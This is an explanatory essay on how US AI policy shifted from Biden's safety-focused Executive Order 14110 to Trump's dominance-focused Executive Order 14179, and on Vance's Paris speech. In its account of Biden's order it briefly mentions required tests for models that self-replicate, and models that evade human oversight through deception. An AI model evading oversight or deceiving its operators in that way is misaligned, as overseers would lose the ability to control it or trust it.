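# "Dominance" and "innovation" in place of "safety" in the Trump administration's AI policy

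## What "safety" meant in United States AI policy before 2025

In United States policy, "AI safety" has loosely covered several worries, including that a system will fail or escape its operators' control and that someone will use it to do harm deliberately. Under President Joe Biden, the term often also included the worry that AI would discriminate against people in hiring, housing or policing. Biden built his main AI policy around safety, signing Executive Order 14110, "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence", on 30 October 2023. Donald Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported, and within days made dominance in AI the goal of federal policy.

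Trump's officials went on to use "safety" sparingly and "innovation" and "dominance" often. Judging how much of the policy changed with the wording requires knowing what "safety" had covered and which parts of that were legally binding.

### What an executive order can and cannot do

An executive order is a written instruction from the president, usually to federal agencies. The Constitution has no clause on such orders, and no statute grants a general power to issue them. *Executive Orders* (Richards 2021), a guide for members of Congress, traces their legal force to the powers that Article II gives the president and to powers that Congress has delegated. An order based on neither has no legal effect. So a president generally needs a statute to make a private company do something.

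A president also cannot use an executive order to spend money that Congress has not appropriated, and the next president can revoke the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) gives an example of repeated reversals. In 1992 George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell their employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed that order in 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton in 2001, and Barack Obama reversed Bush in 2009. Orders can also fail to achieve their aims. In his first week in office, Obama signed an order as a step towards closing the Guantánamo Bay detention facility, which was still open fifteen years later.

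Biden's AI order had all these limits and a few of its own. It created no rights that anyone could enforce in court. Its definition of "agency" excluded independent regulators, so Biden could only "encourage" the Federal Trade Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to consider what he wanted.

### What Biden ordered

The Federal Register's text of *Executive Order 14110* (2023) fills 36 pages. Biden began with eight principles:

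1. AI must be safe and secure, which calls for testing before and after release and for attention to dangers in biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure.
2. The government should promote "responsible innovation, competition, and collaboration".
3. Workers should get training, support and a say in how employers use AI.
4. AI policy must be consistent with equity and civil rights.
5. Consumer protection law still applies when a product uses AI.
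6. Privacy and civil liberties need protection, because AI makes personal data easier to extract and exploit.
7. The government must manage the risks of its own AI use and hire people who understand the technology.
8. The United States should lead the world in safeguards as well as in technology.

After the principles, most of the order directs agencies to produce reports, guidelines and plans, each with a deadline. Section 4.2 also places demands on private companies. In it, Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence, to tell the Secretary of Commerce to require, within 90 days, regular reports from any company that was developing, or meant to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The term covers general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that could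 do well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

It is hard to know in advance whether a model will fit that description, and the order set a simpler test to apply until the Commerce Department wrote its own. The duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Anyone who owned a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second also had to report its location and total computing power. At that maximum rate, the cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days.

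Developers had to tell the government about three things: their training activities and the security around them; who held the model's weights (its learned parameters) and how they guarded them; and the results of red-team tests, along with whatever the company had done in response. Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, was to write guidance for these tests. In the meantime companies had to share the results of any tests they had run on a short list of subjects:

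- whether the model made biological weapons easier for non-state groups to develop, acquire or use
- whether it could find and exploit software vulnerabilities
- whether it could use software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- whether it could replicate itself or spread

Section 4.2 of Biden's executive order required companies to inform the government, but it did not require a licence, set a test that models had to pass, or give the government power to block a release. A company that found something alarming had to report it and describe its precautions, but the order did not then prevent it from going ahead. Biden also used a second statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, to start work on rules requiring cloud providers to report foreign customers training large models on American machines.

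NIST's assignments were even less binding. Biden gave it 270 days to produce guidelines "with the aim of promoting consensus industry standards". They included a generative-AI companion to its AI Risk Management Framework, a companion to its guidance on secure software development, benchmarks for auditing dangerous capabilities, and the red-teaming guidelines. NIST was also to help provide testing environments. Companies could choose whether to follow the guidance. It had legal force mainly through section 4.2, which required companies to report results based on NIST's methods.

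### The concerns inside the word

Section 3 of the order defines 33 terms, but not "safe", "secure" or "trustworthy". Readers have to infer what Biden meant by these words from the tasks he assigned, which fall into roughly three groups of very unequal size.

Loss of control gets the least attention. It appears in the definition of a dual-use foundation model, where one example of a serious risk is a model that evades "human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation", and again in the tests for self-replication, but it has no section of its own. More ordinary accidents get somewhat more attention. The Department of Health and Human Services was to set up a programme to track clinical errors that AI causes in hospitals, and agencies had to assess whether AI was making power grids and other infrastructure more prone to critical failure.

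Misuse takes up much more of the text. Biden ordered the Department of Homeland Security to evaluate how AI might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. He commissioned a study of biosecurity from the National Academies and told the Department of Energy to build tools for testing models in these areas. Agencies that fund life-science research were to require, as a condition of funding, that researchers buy synthetic DNA from companies that screen orders for dangerous sequences. Misuse is also the concern that overlaps most with "AI security", the narrower term for protection against hostile actors and national-security harms such as cyberattacks.

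Biden's executive order addressed discrimination in section 7, separately from the section headed "Ensuring the Safety and Security of AI Technology", but it repeatedly linked the two subjects. Section 7 called for work on AI in sentencing, policing, public benefits, hiring by federal contractors and tenant screening. The order's definition of red-teaming included "harmful or discriminatory outputs" among the flaws to look for. Agencies were to follow minimum practices for any use of AI that affected people's "rights or safety", including assessing and mitigating algorithmic discrimination. The order's fourth principle similarly linked trust to civil rights, stating that Americans could trust AI only once developers were accountable to standards against unlawful discrimination.

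The text gave later critics of the civil-rights provisions good grounds for seeing them as part of a single "safe and trustworthy" package. Those who wanted to keep the weapons testing had equally good grounds for saying it could stand alone, since the list of tests that companies had to report immediately included nothing on discrimination.

### The AI Safety Institute and the Bletchley summit

The Commerce Department announced an AI safety institute in the week Biden signed the order, to carry out the duties he had given the department. The order itself does not mention such an institute. The department placed the institute inside NIST (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2023). Its job was to evaluate the most advanced models, develop standards for testing them and for authenticating AI-generated content, and give researchers places to run tests. Trump's officials later removed "safety" from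 its name.

The announcement coincided with a summit at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023, which the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) called the first of its kind. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The declaration used "safety" more narrowly than Biden had. It located "particular safety risks" at the frontier, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and attributed them to intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It also mentioned fairness, privacy and bias, but listed them alongside safety rather than as part of it. The word therefore had no settled scope, even in the same week and with the same government involved.

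Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that "safety fosters innovation" in the U.S. Department of Commerce's May 2024 release *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, which also announced plans for an international network of AI safety institutes. By the order's first anniversary, the department had a staffed institute and a safety consortium of about 280 members.

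By late 2024, the emphasis was already shifting towards security and innovation. In October, Biden issued a memorandum to the national-security agencies, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Its full title has "leadership" near the start and "safety, security, and trustworthiness" near the end. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Statement on White House National Security Memorandum* (2024), the memorandum also made the safety institute the government's primary point of contact on AI. A month later, the safety institute formed a taskforce with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. The U.S. Department of Commerce, still under Biden, described the taskforce's purpose as addressing national security concerns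 and strengthening "American leadership in AI innovation".

### "Innovation" and "leadership" before 2025

Neither "innovation" nor "dominance" was new to AI policy even in 2023. Innovation was one of the eight principles in Biden's order that year, and it had a long section that covered easier visas for AI researchers, a pilot programme to share computing resources with academics, four new research institutes and guidance on patents. Leadership also had a principle and a section, though Biden wrote that it was "not measured solely by the technological advancements our country makes". The order also used "dominant" to describe companies. Biden wanted regulators to stop dominant companies from using their control of chips, data and computing power against competitors.

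Trump had used much the same vocabulary in his first term. The stated policy of *Executive Order 13859*, "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence" (2019), was to "sustain and enhance" the country's scientific, technological and economic lead. Trump wanted to reduce barriers to using AI and also wanted "safe testing and deployment", public trust, and protection for civil liberties and privacy. He asked NIST for a plan on standards for "reliable, robust, and trustworthy systems".

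Trump issued *Executive Order 13960* (2020), which has "Trustworthy" in its title, in the last weeks of his first term. He set nine principles for the government's own AI, one of them headed "Safe, secure, and resilient". He told agencies to respect civil rights, test their systems regularly, and keep a way to switch off any that did not work as intended. Biden built on the order in 2023 by assigning the duties of Trump's "responsible officials" to the new chief AI officers he was placing in each agency.

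The two presidents' orders still differed in substance. Trump's 2020 order applied only to the government's own systems and excluded defence, national security and research. Neither of his orders imposed reporting requirements on AI developers. His 2020 order mentioned civil rights but did not use the words "equity", "bias" or "discrimination", whereas Biden devoted a whole section to them. On other matters, the two presidents differed less than the speeches suggested. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, found continuity from Trump to Biden and back to Trump in the wish to shape global standards, limited willingness to negotiate with Beijing, and controls on selling advanced chips to China. Those controls began under Trump in 2020, and Biden's Commerce Department expanded them four times.

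### The 2024 promise to repeal the order

Trump first promised to cancel Biden's order at a rally in late 2023, where he also pledged to ban the use of AI to censor Americans' speech, according to Defense One (2024). The Republican Party (2024) adopted the promise in its platform of 8 July 2024, in a two-sentence passage under the heading "Champion Innovation", between passages on cryptocurrency and space. The party pledged to repeal the "dangerous" order, which it said "hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology, and to support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing" instead.

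The party gave two reasons but did not say which provisions either referred to. The complaint about left-wing ideas fits the sections on equity and civil rights, which had begun to have effects by then. Defense One noted guidance on the government's use of AI in areas such as benefits, and a final rule applying nondiscrimination requirements to AI in health programmes. The complaint about innovation is harder to match to a provision. The reporting duty is the obvious candidate, but it applied only above a very high computing threshold and did not stop anyone from building or releasing a model. The platform's AI passage applies the word "dangerous" to the order rather than the technology. It does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, either to dismiss those risks or to promise another way of handling them.

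In *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI executive order*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute made a different objection, that Biden had claimed "so much unilateral authority" over AI that he politicised the subject and derailed bipartisan work on legislation. It is impossible to know whether Congress would otherwise have passed anything. But Thierer was right that Biden had acted alone, so a successor could repeal the order without a vote in Congress.

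The Republican Party also did not promise "dominance" in AI in that passage, though the fourth promise of its 2024 platform was to make America the world's "dominant" energy producer.

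## January 2025: revoking the Biden order and making dominance the goal

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI, part of a long list of repeals. On 23 January he signed Executive Order 14179, which deals only with AI and makes American dominance the aim of policy.

Many accounts treat the two orders as one. A commentary published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes a single order on Trump's first day that revoked Biden's order and promised to remove "barriers" to American leadership. The administration probably caused some of the confusion. The White House fact sheet for the second order, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), includes the revocation in a list of what "today's" order did. But Trump had revoked Biden's order three days earlier, and the order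 he signed on 23 January refers to it as "the revoked Executive Order 14110".

### The revocation of 20 January

Trump revoked Biden's AI order in *Executive Order 14148* (2025), "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions". The order cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, according to a later White House order. The AI order is 59th on the list, between an order on Covid-19 vaccination rules for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank.

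The order's opening section justifies the whole list of revocations by citing diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism". It does not mention AI, innovation or China. Trump gave his reasons for repealing the AI order during the campaign and on 23 January.

Trump also told the heads of his domestic and economic policy councils to review everything agencies had done under the 78 documents and to rescind, replace or amend it "as appropriate". He gave his National Security Advisor 45 days to review Biden's national security memoranda, including the October 2024 memorandum on AI, and recommend which to cancel.

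### What Executive Order 14179 contains

The White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", fits on two pages and has six sections.

In section 1, which states the order's purpose, Trump credits free markets, research institutions and "entrepreneurial spirit" for America's position in AI. To keep that position, he writes, the country must develop systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He says the order revokes "certain existing AI policies and directives" that act as barriers to innovation, though no later section revokes anything by name.

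Section 2, a single sentence, makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump names three purposes for this: national security, a competitive economy and human flourishing. Section 3 uses an existing statute's definition of AI.

Section 4 gave Trump's science adviser, his special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency, and his National Security Advisor 180 days to send him an action plan for achieving the policy in section 2. The deadline was 22 July, and the White House published the plan a day later.

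Under Section 5, the same three officials were to review "immediately" every policy, regulation or other action that agencies had taken under Biden's order, and identify any that "are or may be inconsistent with, or present obstacles to" the new policy. Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind those actions as far as the law allowed. Where that took time, they were to grant every available exemption in the meantime.

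The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies operate, also had 60 days to revise two memoranda on the government's use and purchase of AI. Fortune reported that Biden's directive had required agencies to stop using AI tools unless they could show that the tools were not harming the public. Section 6 of the order contains standard legal provisions, including one that the order creates no enforceable rights.

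The review in section 5 was very broad because it covered any measure that "may be inconsistent" with the goal of dominance. But officials could keep any Biden-era measure they thought compatible with that goal, and Trump gave them no list of measures they had to drop.

### Safety, barriers and bias in the new text

The words "safety", "risk" and "discrimination" do not appear in Executive Order 14179, and "safe" appears only once, in the title of Biden's order. Trump left out accidents, misuse and loss of control without arguing that they were unlikely. Officials could keep working on weapons or cyberattacks under "national security", one of the three purposes in section 2, but loss of control and ordinary accidents had no such obvious place.

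"Dominance" also appears only once. Trump took the verbs "sustain and enhance" from his 2019 order and paired them with a stronger noun. He did not define dominance or say how to measure it, whether by the best model, the most chips or the largest share of the world market. Without a definition, it is hard to tell whether a rule obstructs dominance, which matters for section 5.

Trump did not define "barriers" either. The only documents he identified were Biden's order and the two budget office memoranda. The fact sheet refers to "unnecessarily burdensome requirements for companies developing and deploying AI", which fits the duty to report on large training runs but fits the memoranda poorly, because they governed federal agencies. So in practice, "barriers" included safeguards on the government's own AI as well as requirements for private developers.

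The phrase "ideological bias or engineered social agendas" is the nearest thing in the new order to Biden's language on discrimination. Biden, however, was mainly concerned with people who lose a job, a flat or a benefit because a system treats their group unfairly, whereas Trump was concerned with the political slant of the system or its builders. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (2025) connected the complaint about left-wing ideas to worries among Elon Musk and other Trump allies about "woke AI" chatbots.

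A hiring tool with no political slant could still reject qualified applicants because of their race. If a company adjusted its model to prevent this, critics might call the adjustment an engineered social agenda, and Trump's order contains no test for deciding whether it is one. Civil-rights statutes stayed in force, since no executive order can repeal them, but the revocation of Biden's order three days earlier had already cancelled his instructions to agencies on applying those statutes to AI.

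### What ended and what survived

The duty to report ended on 20 January. Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) reported that the revocation "immediately halts" key safety and transparency requirements for developers. Companies had been reporting in confidence, and The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that the public knew little about how the exchanges worked. Outsiders therefore cannot say how useful the reports were or how much they burdened the companies.

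Biden's Commerce Department had been trying to make the duty permanent. In September 2024, its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a regulation, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). According to the law firm Steptoe, it would have required developers and owners of large computing clusters to report every quarter and answer the bureau's questions. The proposal relied mainly on the Defense Production Act and Biden's order, and Trump revoked the order.

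Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) reported that September that the proposal was still on the department's spring 2025 agenda, among rules at the "final rule stage". The entry did not require anyone to report anything, and officials may simply have left it there. But the Defense Production Act remained available to any president who wanted to try again to require reporting.

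Most of what Biden had ordered was already finished. Agencies had spent over a year studying AI's effects on cybersecurity, education, workplaces and public benefits. "The reports have been written and the recommendations generated," said Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology. Companies and state governments could still use the reports and recommendations after the order was revoked.

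Several of Biden's other AI measures outlasted the revocation:

- **The AI Safety Institute** stayed open under its old name for a few more months. Biden's order had not mentioned it, so revoking the order did not abolish it.
- **The budget office memoranda** remained in force until the office replaced them that spring.
- **Biden's rule on chip exports**, issued in January 2025, would have restricted sales of AI chips to more than 100 countries. It was due to take effect on 15 May. Shortly before that date, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it, according to the law firm Reed Smith.
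- **Biden's order on AI infrastructure**, Executive Order 14141 of 14 January 2025, was meant to speed up the building of data centres and encourage them to use renewable energy. Asked about it a week later, Trump did not seem to know the order but said he would keep it: "That sounds to me like it's something that I would like." He revoked it on 23 July, in an order that offered data centres financial support and faster environmental reviews, as a summary by the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation, CBCF's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), explains.
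- **The national security memorandum on AI** lasted until June 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) then dismissed it as "an outdated document" that had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates".

Trump's handling of Biden's infrastructure order suggests that he was not revoking orders simply because Biden had signed them. He liked the building programme when reporters described it to him, and the order he replaced it with six months later pursued the same goal more aggressively.

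### The consultation on the action plan

On 6 February 2025 the White House science office asked the public what the action plan should contain. Lynne Parker, the office's principal deputy director, called the request the "first step in securing and advancing American AI dominance" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy*). The comment period closed on 15 March. NITRD, the federal office that ran the consultation, counted 10,068 responses (*Comments Received in Response to*).

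More than 9,000 comments came from individuals, nearly all of them worried about AI companies training models on copyrighted work, according to the IAPP's analysis. About 755 came from organisations, which were split between wanting faster innovation and wanting more federal guardrails. Many favoured some safeguards for high-risk uses. Only a few made "woke AI" a priority, although freedom from ideological bias was the first condition Trump had set for American leadership.

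The leading AI companies readily adopted the new language. OpenAI (2025) put Trump's policy sentence at the top of its submission but left out the word "AI", so the goal became "America's global dominance". It also described a contest with a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". In its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), Google welcomed the dominance goal and complained that policymakers had "paid disproportionate attention to the risks". It described a "global AI competition" but mentioned China only in a passage on patents. Anthropic (2025), which had a reputation for caution, hoped that America would remain "dominant over China and our other adversaries". Meta argued that open models were essential to "ensure American AI dominance", in a submission quoted in *America crafts an AI action plan*, an article in the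 technology newsletter Platformer.

The companies shared a vocabulary but made different proposals, and each could present its own as the way to stay ahead. On exports, Anthropic wanted tighter controls on chips, including the H20, a chip designed for sale to China. Google thought Biden's export rule put "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud providers. OpenAI wanted to keep the rule's three tiers of countries but move more countries into the most trusted one. Meta opposed controls on exporting open models.

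OpenAI and Google also wanted federal law to override state rules on frontier models. OpenAI counted 781 AI-related bills in the states that year and suggested relief from state rules in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. It also asked for the right to train on copyrighted material, warning that without that right "the race for AI is effectively over". Platformer observed that OpenAI and Meta were using the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, to justify policies they had wanted before DeepSeek became widely known.

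The word "safety" became rare in these documents, though slightly less so than Platformer reported. Platformer counted one use each by OpenAI and Google and none by Meta, but OpenAI used the word three times, once in the name of the AI Safety Institute and twice in a passage about international standards and regulators.

AI companies continued to raise these concerns. Google wanted the government to be able to test frontier models for dangers involving cyberattacks and biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. OpenAI proposed "reimagining" the Safety Institute as a single point of contact for companies, while Anthropic asked Trump to preserve it. Anthropic also reported "concerning improvements" in its newest model's ability to help with parts of biological weapons development, and said that developers should have to test for critical national security risks if evidence showed that such risks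 existed. Anthropic presented this proposal as a national security measure. It was stronger than Biden's reporting requirement, which did not require companies to run any tests.

The companies still used the word "safety" when they wrote together. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), whose members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, urged the government to keep supporting "the science of AI security and safety". It seems likely that the companies chose words to suit their reader, and that their views on testing had changed less than the language they used.

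In *OpenAI #11*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accused OpenAI of "full jingoism" and criticised Anthropic for pushing existential risk aside. Testing for weapons is easy to defend as national security, but work on the danger that a system might escape its makers' control is harder to defend that way. On that danger, Anthropic's submission proposes little more than a study of how to keep "sufficient control" over highly autonomous models.

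### The case for the order and the case against it

The White House argued that Biden's requirements would stifle private innovation and so threaten American leadership. Its fact sheet does not name a requirement, estimate a cost or identify a product that the order delayed. Some supporters in the industry were no more specific. Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale, called the order too long and said he strongly agreed with parts of it, but declined to name any harmful part.

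Bob Gourley, a former chief technology officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency, wrote in a post quoted by The Washington Times (2025) that most of AI's problems "require an ability to innovate faster". If he is right, a rule that slows developers down also delays fixes to their systems. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had similarly argued that America would "hamstring" itself with regulation while China pressed ahead. Both arguments need evidence that a reporting requirement limited to the largest training runs was slowing companies down, and there is little such evidence.

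The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, also objected on legal grounds that Biden had based his authority over developers on a Cold War defence law, even though broad worries about "societal harms" such as discrimination and job losses had driven the order as a whole. This is a fair criticism of the method, but it is less persuasive against the reporting duty, which focused on weapons, cyberattacks and models that might copy themselves.

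Critics of the repeal were in a difficult position because much of Biden's order had already been carried out. Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, argued that Americans distrust AI more than people in most developed countries do, and that protecting their rights and safety would make them more willing to use it. The Center for AI Policy's *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025) also accepted Trump's aim of leadership but warned that "today's AI is fundamentally insecure and unreliable". The Open Markets Institute's *Open Markets Proposes Alternative to the OSTP's Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* objected to how the government was pursuing that aim, arguing that officials were confusing innovation with the protection of a few monopolies.

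The legal scholar Gilad Abiri made the fullest attack in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He accepted that AI raises real national security problems but argued that giving up safety oversight would not solve them, for three reasons. First, leads in AI do not last; the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two in thirteen months. Second, well-designed rules often help innovation by reducing uncertainty. Third, weaker oversight makes everyone less secure, because dangerous capabilities spread to rivals and to small groups.

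The first of these reasons can also support the opposite conclusion. If a lead lasts only months, a government that cares about dominance may think each month more valuable. Abiri's third reason is stronger, since staying ahead of China does not stop a terrorist from misusing an American model. But he was arguing against deregulation in general, and the January orders removed only one significant duty on developers.

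After the revocation, the government could no longer require developers to share their test results. Some testing with government continued voluntarily. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet a month later, having put it through voluntary security exercises with the American and British institutes.

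## February 2025: Vice President Vance's speech in Paris

On 11 February 2025, while the White House was collecting comments on its action plan, Vice President JD Vance gave his first speech abroad in office, to world leaders at the AI Action Summit in Paris. In the transcript, published as *Remarks* (Vance 2025), he opens by saying "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety" and that he has come to talk about "AI opportunity" instead. He spoke for about fifteen minutes and used the word "safety" five times, the last time to say that concerns about it would not disappear.

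### From "safety" to "action"

France had shifted the summit's focus away from safety before Vance arrived. Britain called the first meeting in the series, at Bletchley Park in 2023, the AI Safety Summit, and a second followed in Seoul in May 2024. France called its meeting the AI Action Summit. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that "action" meant getting people to adopt AI, and that President Emmanuel Macron wanted a mood of optimism. He also wanted to attract investors, and France announced €109 billion in investment commitments. The summit brought in more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, whereas Britain had capped its own at 100 people from 30 countries.

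European leaders were also softening their position on regulation. According to DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025), Macron promised that Europe would "simplify" its rules and "resynchronize with the rest of the world".

### What Vance argued

Vance said he had four main points:

1. American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", and the United States would be the partner of choice for other countries and businesses.
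2. "Excessive regulation" could kill the industry "just as it's taking off".
3. AI must stay free of ideological bias, and American AI must not become a tool of "authoritarian censorship".
4. The administration would keep AI's growth "pro-worker".

The law firm Mintz, in *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities*, put Vance's first point under the heading "Secure American AI Dominance". Vance himself never said "dominance", although Trump had made it official policy less than three weeks earlier. He called the United States "the leader", and said "dominated" only once, when warning about an AI industry controlled by "massive players". Perhaps "dominance" seemed the wrong word for an audience of governments he hoped would buy American technology.

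The two laws Vance criticised by name were the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms handle content, and the GDPR, which protects personal data. Neither is an AI safety law. He said that the GDPR landed small firms with "endless legal compliance costs" and that some had blocked European users. If he is right, these are real burdens, but they come from privacy rules. He did not mention the EU's AI Act by name or identify any AI product that a safety rule had stopped.

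He also attributed America's lead to its "open regulatory environment", citing an estimate that the country would attract over half of the roughly $700 billion in global AI spending in 2028. Biden's order had been in force for most of the fifteen months before the speech, so the American industry's success is hard to reconcile with the view that such rules strangle investment. Vance did accept some regulation, and asked for "international regulatory regimes" that would help AI develop.

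When Vance discussed the Digital Services Act, he came close to saying that "safety" had been a cover for censorship, though he never said so outright. He agreed that the internet should be a safe place and that it was legitimate to stop a predator from reaching a child, but he said it was quite different to keep an adult from an opinion that "the government thinks is misinformation."

Vance's examples from AI were image generators that had shown George Washington as black and American soldiers of the First World War as women. He blamed "ahistorical social agendas" advanced by governments, businesses and nonprofits, but cited no safety rule that had produced the pictures. He also promised that the administration would "ensure" that American systems were free from ideological bias. That promise is in tension with his defence of free speech, because officials would have to decide what counts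 as bias.

The speech's most famous sentence, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," comes about seven minutes in, during a passage on electricity. Vance had just complained that friendly countries were deindustrialising and driving reliable power off their grids, while the AI industry needed a lot of power and chips. He said the AI future would be won by building, and named power plants and chip factories. He then praised people who work with their hands and contrasted the "world of bits" with the "world of atoms".

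In context, the sentence is mostly about energy and industry. It still dismisses safety, and it implies a choice that Vance did not explain, since testing a model does not delay a power station. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in *Emergency blog post* after the speech that Biden's January 2025 order on data centres had "tied energy and security together".

Vance took some dangers seriously. He said that authoritarian regimes had "stolen and used AI" to strengthen their military intelligence and surveillance, capture foreign data and spread propaganda. He promised to protect American AI and chips "from theft and misuse" and to stop adversaries from acquiring capabilities "that threaten all of our people". He did not name China, but his warning about cheap, subsidised 5G equipment left little doubt that he meant it. Brundage welcomed the promise to protect AI and chips, and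 took the separate mention of the two to mean that Vance wanted to protect model weights or secret algorithms as well as hardware. He called security "the new safety" in some respects, since it was neglected and urgent but, he hoped, less partisan.

But security in this sense covers only part of what Biden's officials had meant by safety. Vance said nothing about terrorists using an American model to make a biological weapon, about accidents, or about operators losing control of a system.

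Vance returned to safety at the end of the speech, comparing AI to a sabre he had held the day before. The sabre had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French hero of the American Revolution. Vance said such weapons are "dangerous in the wrong hands" but serve liberty and prosperity in the right ones, and that holding back on AI would be a mistake with consequences far beyond the stock market. He added that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window, but focus matters", and that the focus now had to be on opportunity.

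In this passage, Vance accepted that some safety concerns were legitimate but ranked them below economic opportunity. He did not say which concerns he meant or who would handle them. Brundage, who admitted he was reading between the lines, inferred that Vance might accept very light rules aimed at the most extreme risks. The sabre comparison suggests a narrower view, because a sword is dangerous because of the person holding it. The comparison doesn't cover a system that does something none of its users intended.

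Vance said AI would "never replace human beings" and promised American workers a say in major policy decisions. Brundage, who had helped build a team working on AI's effect on jobs, replied that "there is no plan" to make AI a tool for workers instead of a replacement for them.

### Do safety rules protect large firms?

Vance told the leaders in the room that the people "most aggressively demanding" regulation were very often those who already had an advantage in the market. When a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, he said, politicians should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent.

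Economists call the danger regulatory capture. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) traces the theory to George Stigler's 1971 work. A large company may stand to gain or lose a great deal of money from a rule while each consumer has very little at stake, so the company tries much harder to influence it. Capture can happen without corruption, because regulators rely on the industry's expertise, people move between government and companies, and companies help decide which problems get attention. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, argues that AI is especially exposed because the technology changes quickly, companies know far more than their regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

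Safety rules can favour large firms even when nobody has lobbied for the rules. *Certified Safe* (2024), which sets out how governments might approve frontier models, concedes that small companies may be unable to afford an expensive approval process, and that frequent applicants are likely to win approval faster and with less evidence. The paper suggests subsidies for small and new firms, and notes that rules covering only the largest projects would affect few small firms.

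So Vance's argument is strongest against a mandatory licence that costs every developer roughly the same. It is much weaker against Biden's reporting duty, because the main threshold was high enough to exempt nearly all of the "startups and the grad students" Vance wanted to protect. The lower threshold for biological models might have covered some smaller groups, and a fixed threshold covers more companies as computing gets cheaper, but officials can deal with both problems by changing the thresholds.

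The biggest companies were also probably not the ones pressing hardest for rules. At the same summit, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Sky News that Europeans "don't have to regulate more", according to the Los Angeles Times article *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe*. A month later, OpenAI and Google asked Trump for relief from state laws. Anthropic fits Vance's description better. In its statement on the summit, it called on governments to enforce transparency about developers' safety plans and to help measure dangerous capabilities, with outside evaluators taking part.

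*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, observes that large technology firms have often exploited existing rules instead of seeking new ones to keep competitors out. If concentrated interests get their way in politics, as Stigler thought, a large company's request for less regulation deserves as much suspicion as a request for more.

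Brundage shared the worry about capture, and had left OpenAI partly so that people would take his views on policy more seriously. But he pointed out that many people outside the large companies were also warning of serious risks. Company leaders also kept talking about catastrophe under Trump, when they had little to gain from it. He cited a new international report on AI risks, which he thought was well protected from industry influence. About a hundred experts had contributed to it under Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award.

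Vance's test is also weak because it treats benefit to the public and benefit to the incumbent as alternatives. A rule that prevents a serious attack may also suit the company that proposed it. The company's motive is a good reason to examine the rule closely, but it does not show whether the rule works.

### Two refusals to sign

About sixty countries and international bodies, including China, signed the summit's declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain did not. In the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the signatories say they want AI to be "human rights based, human-centric, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". The words "safe", "secure" and "trustworthy" are also in the title of the order Trump had just revoked.

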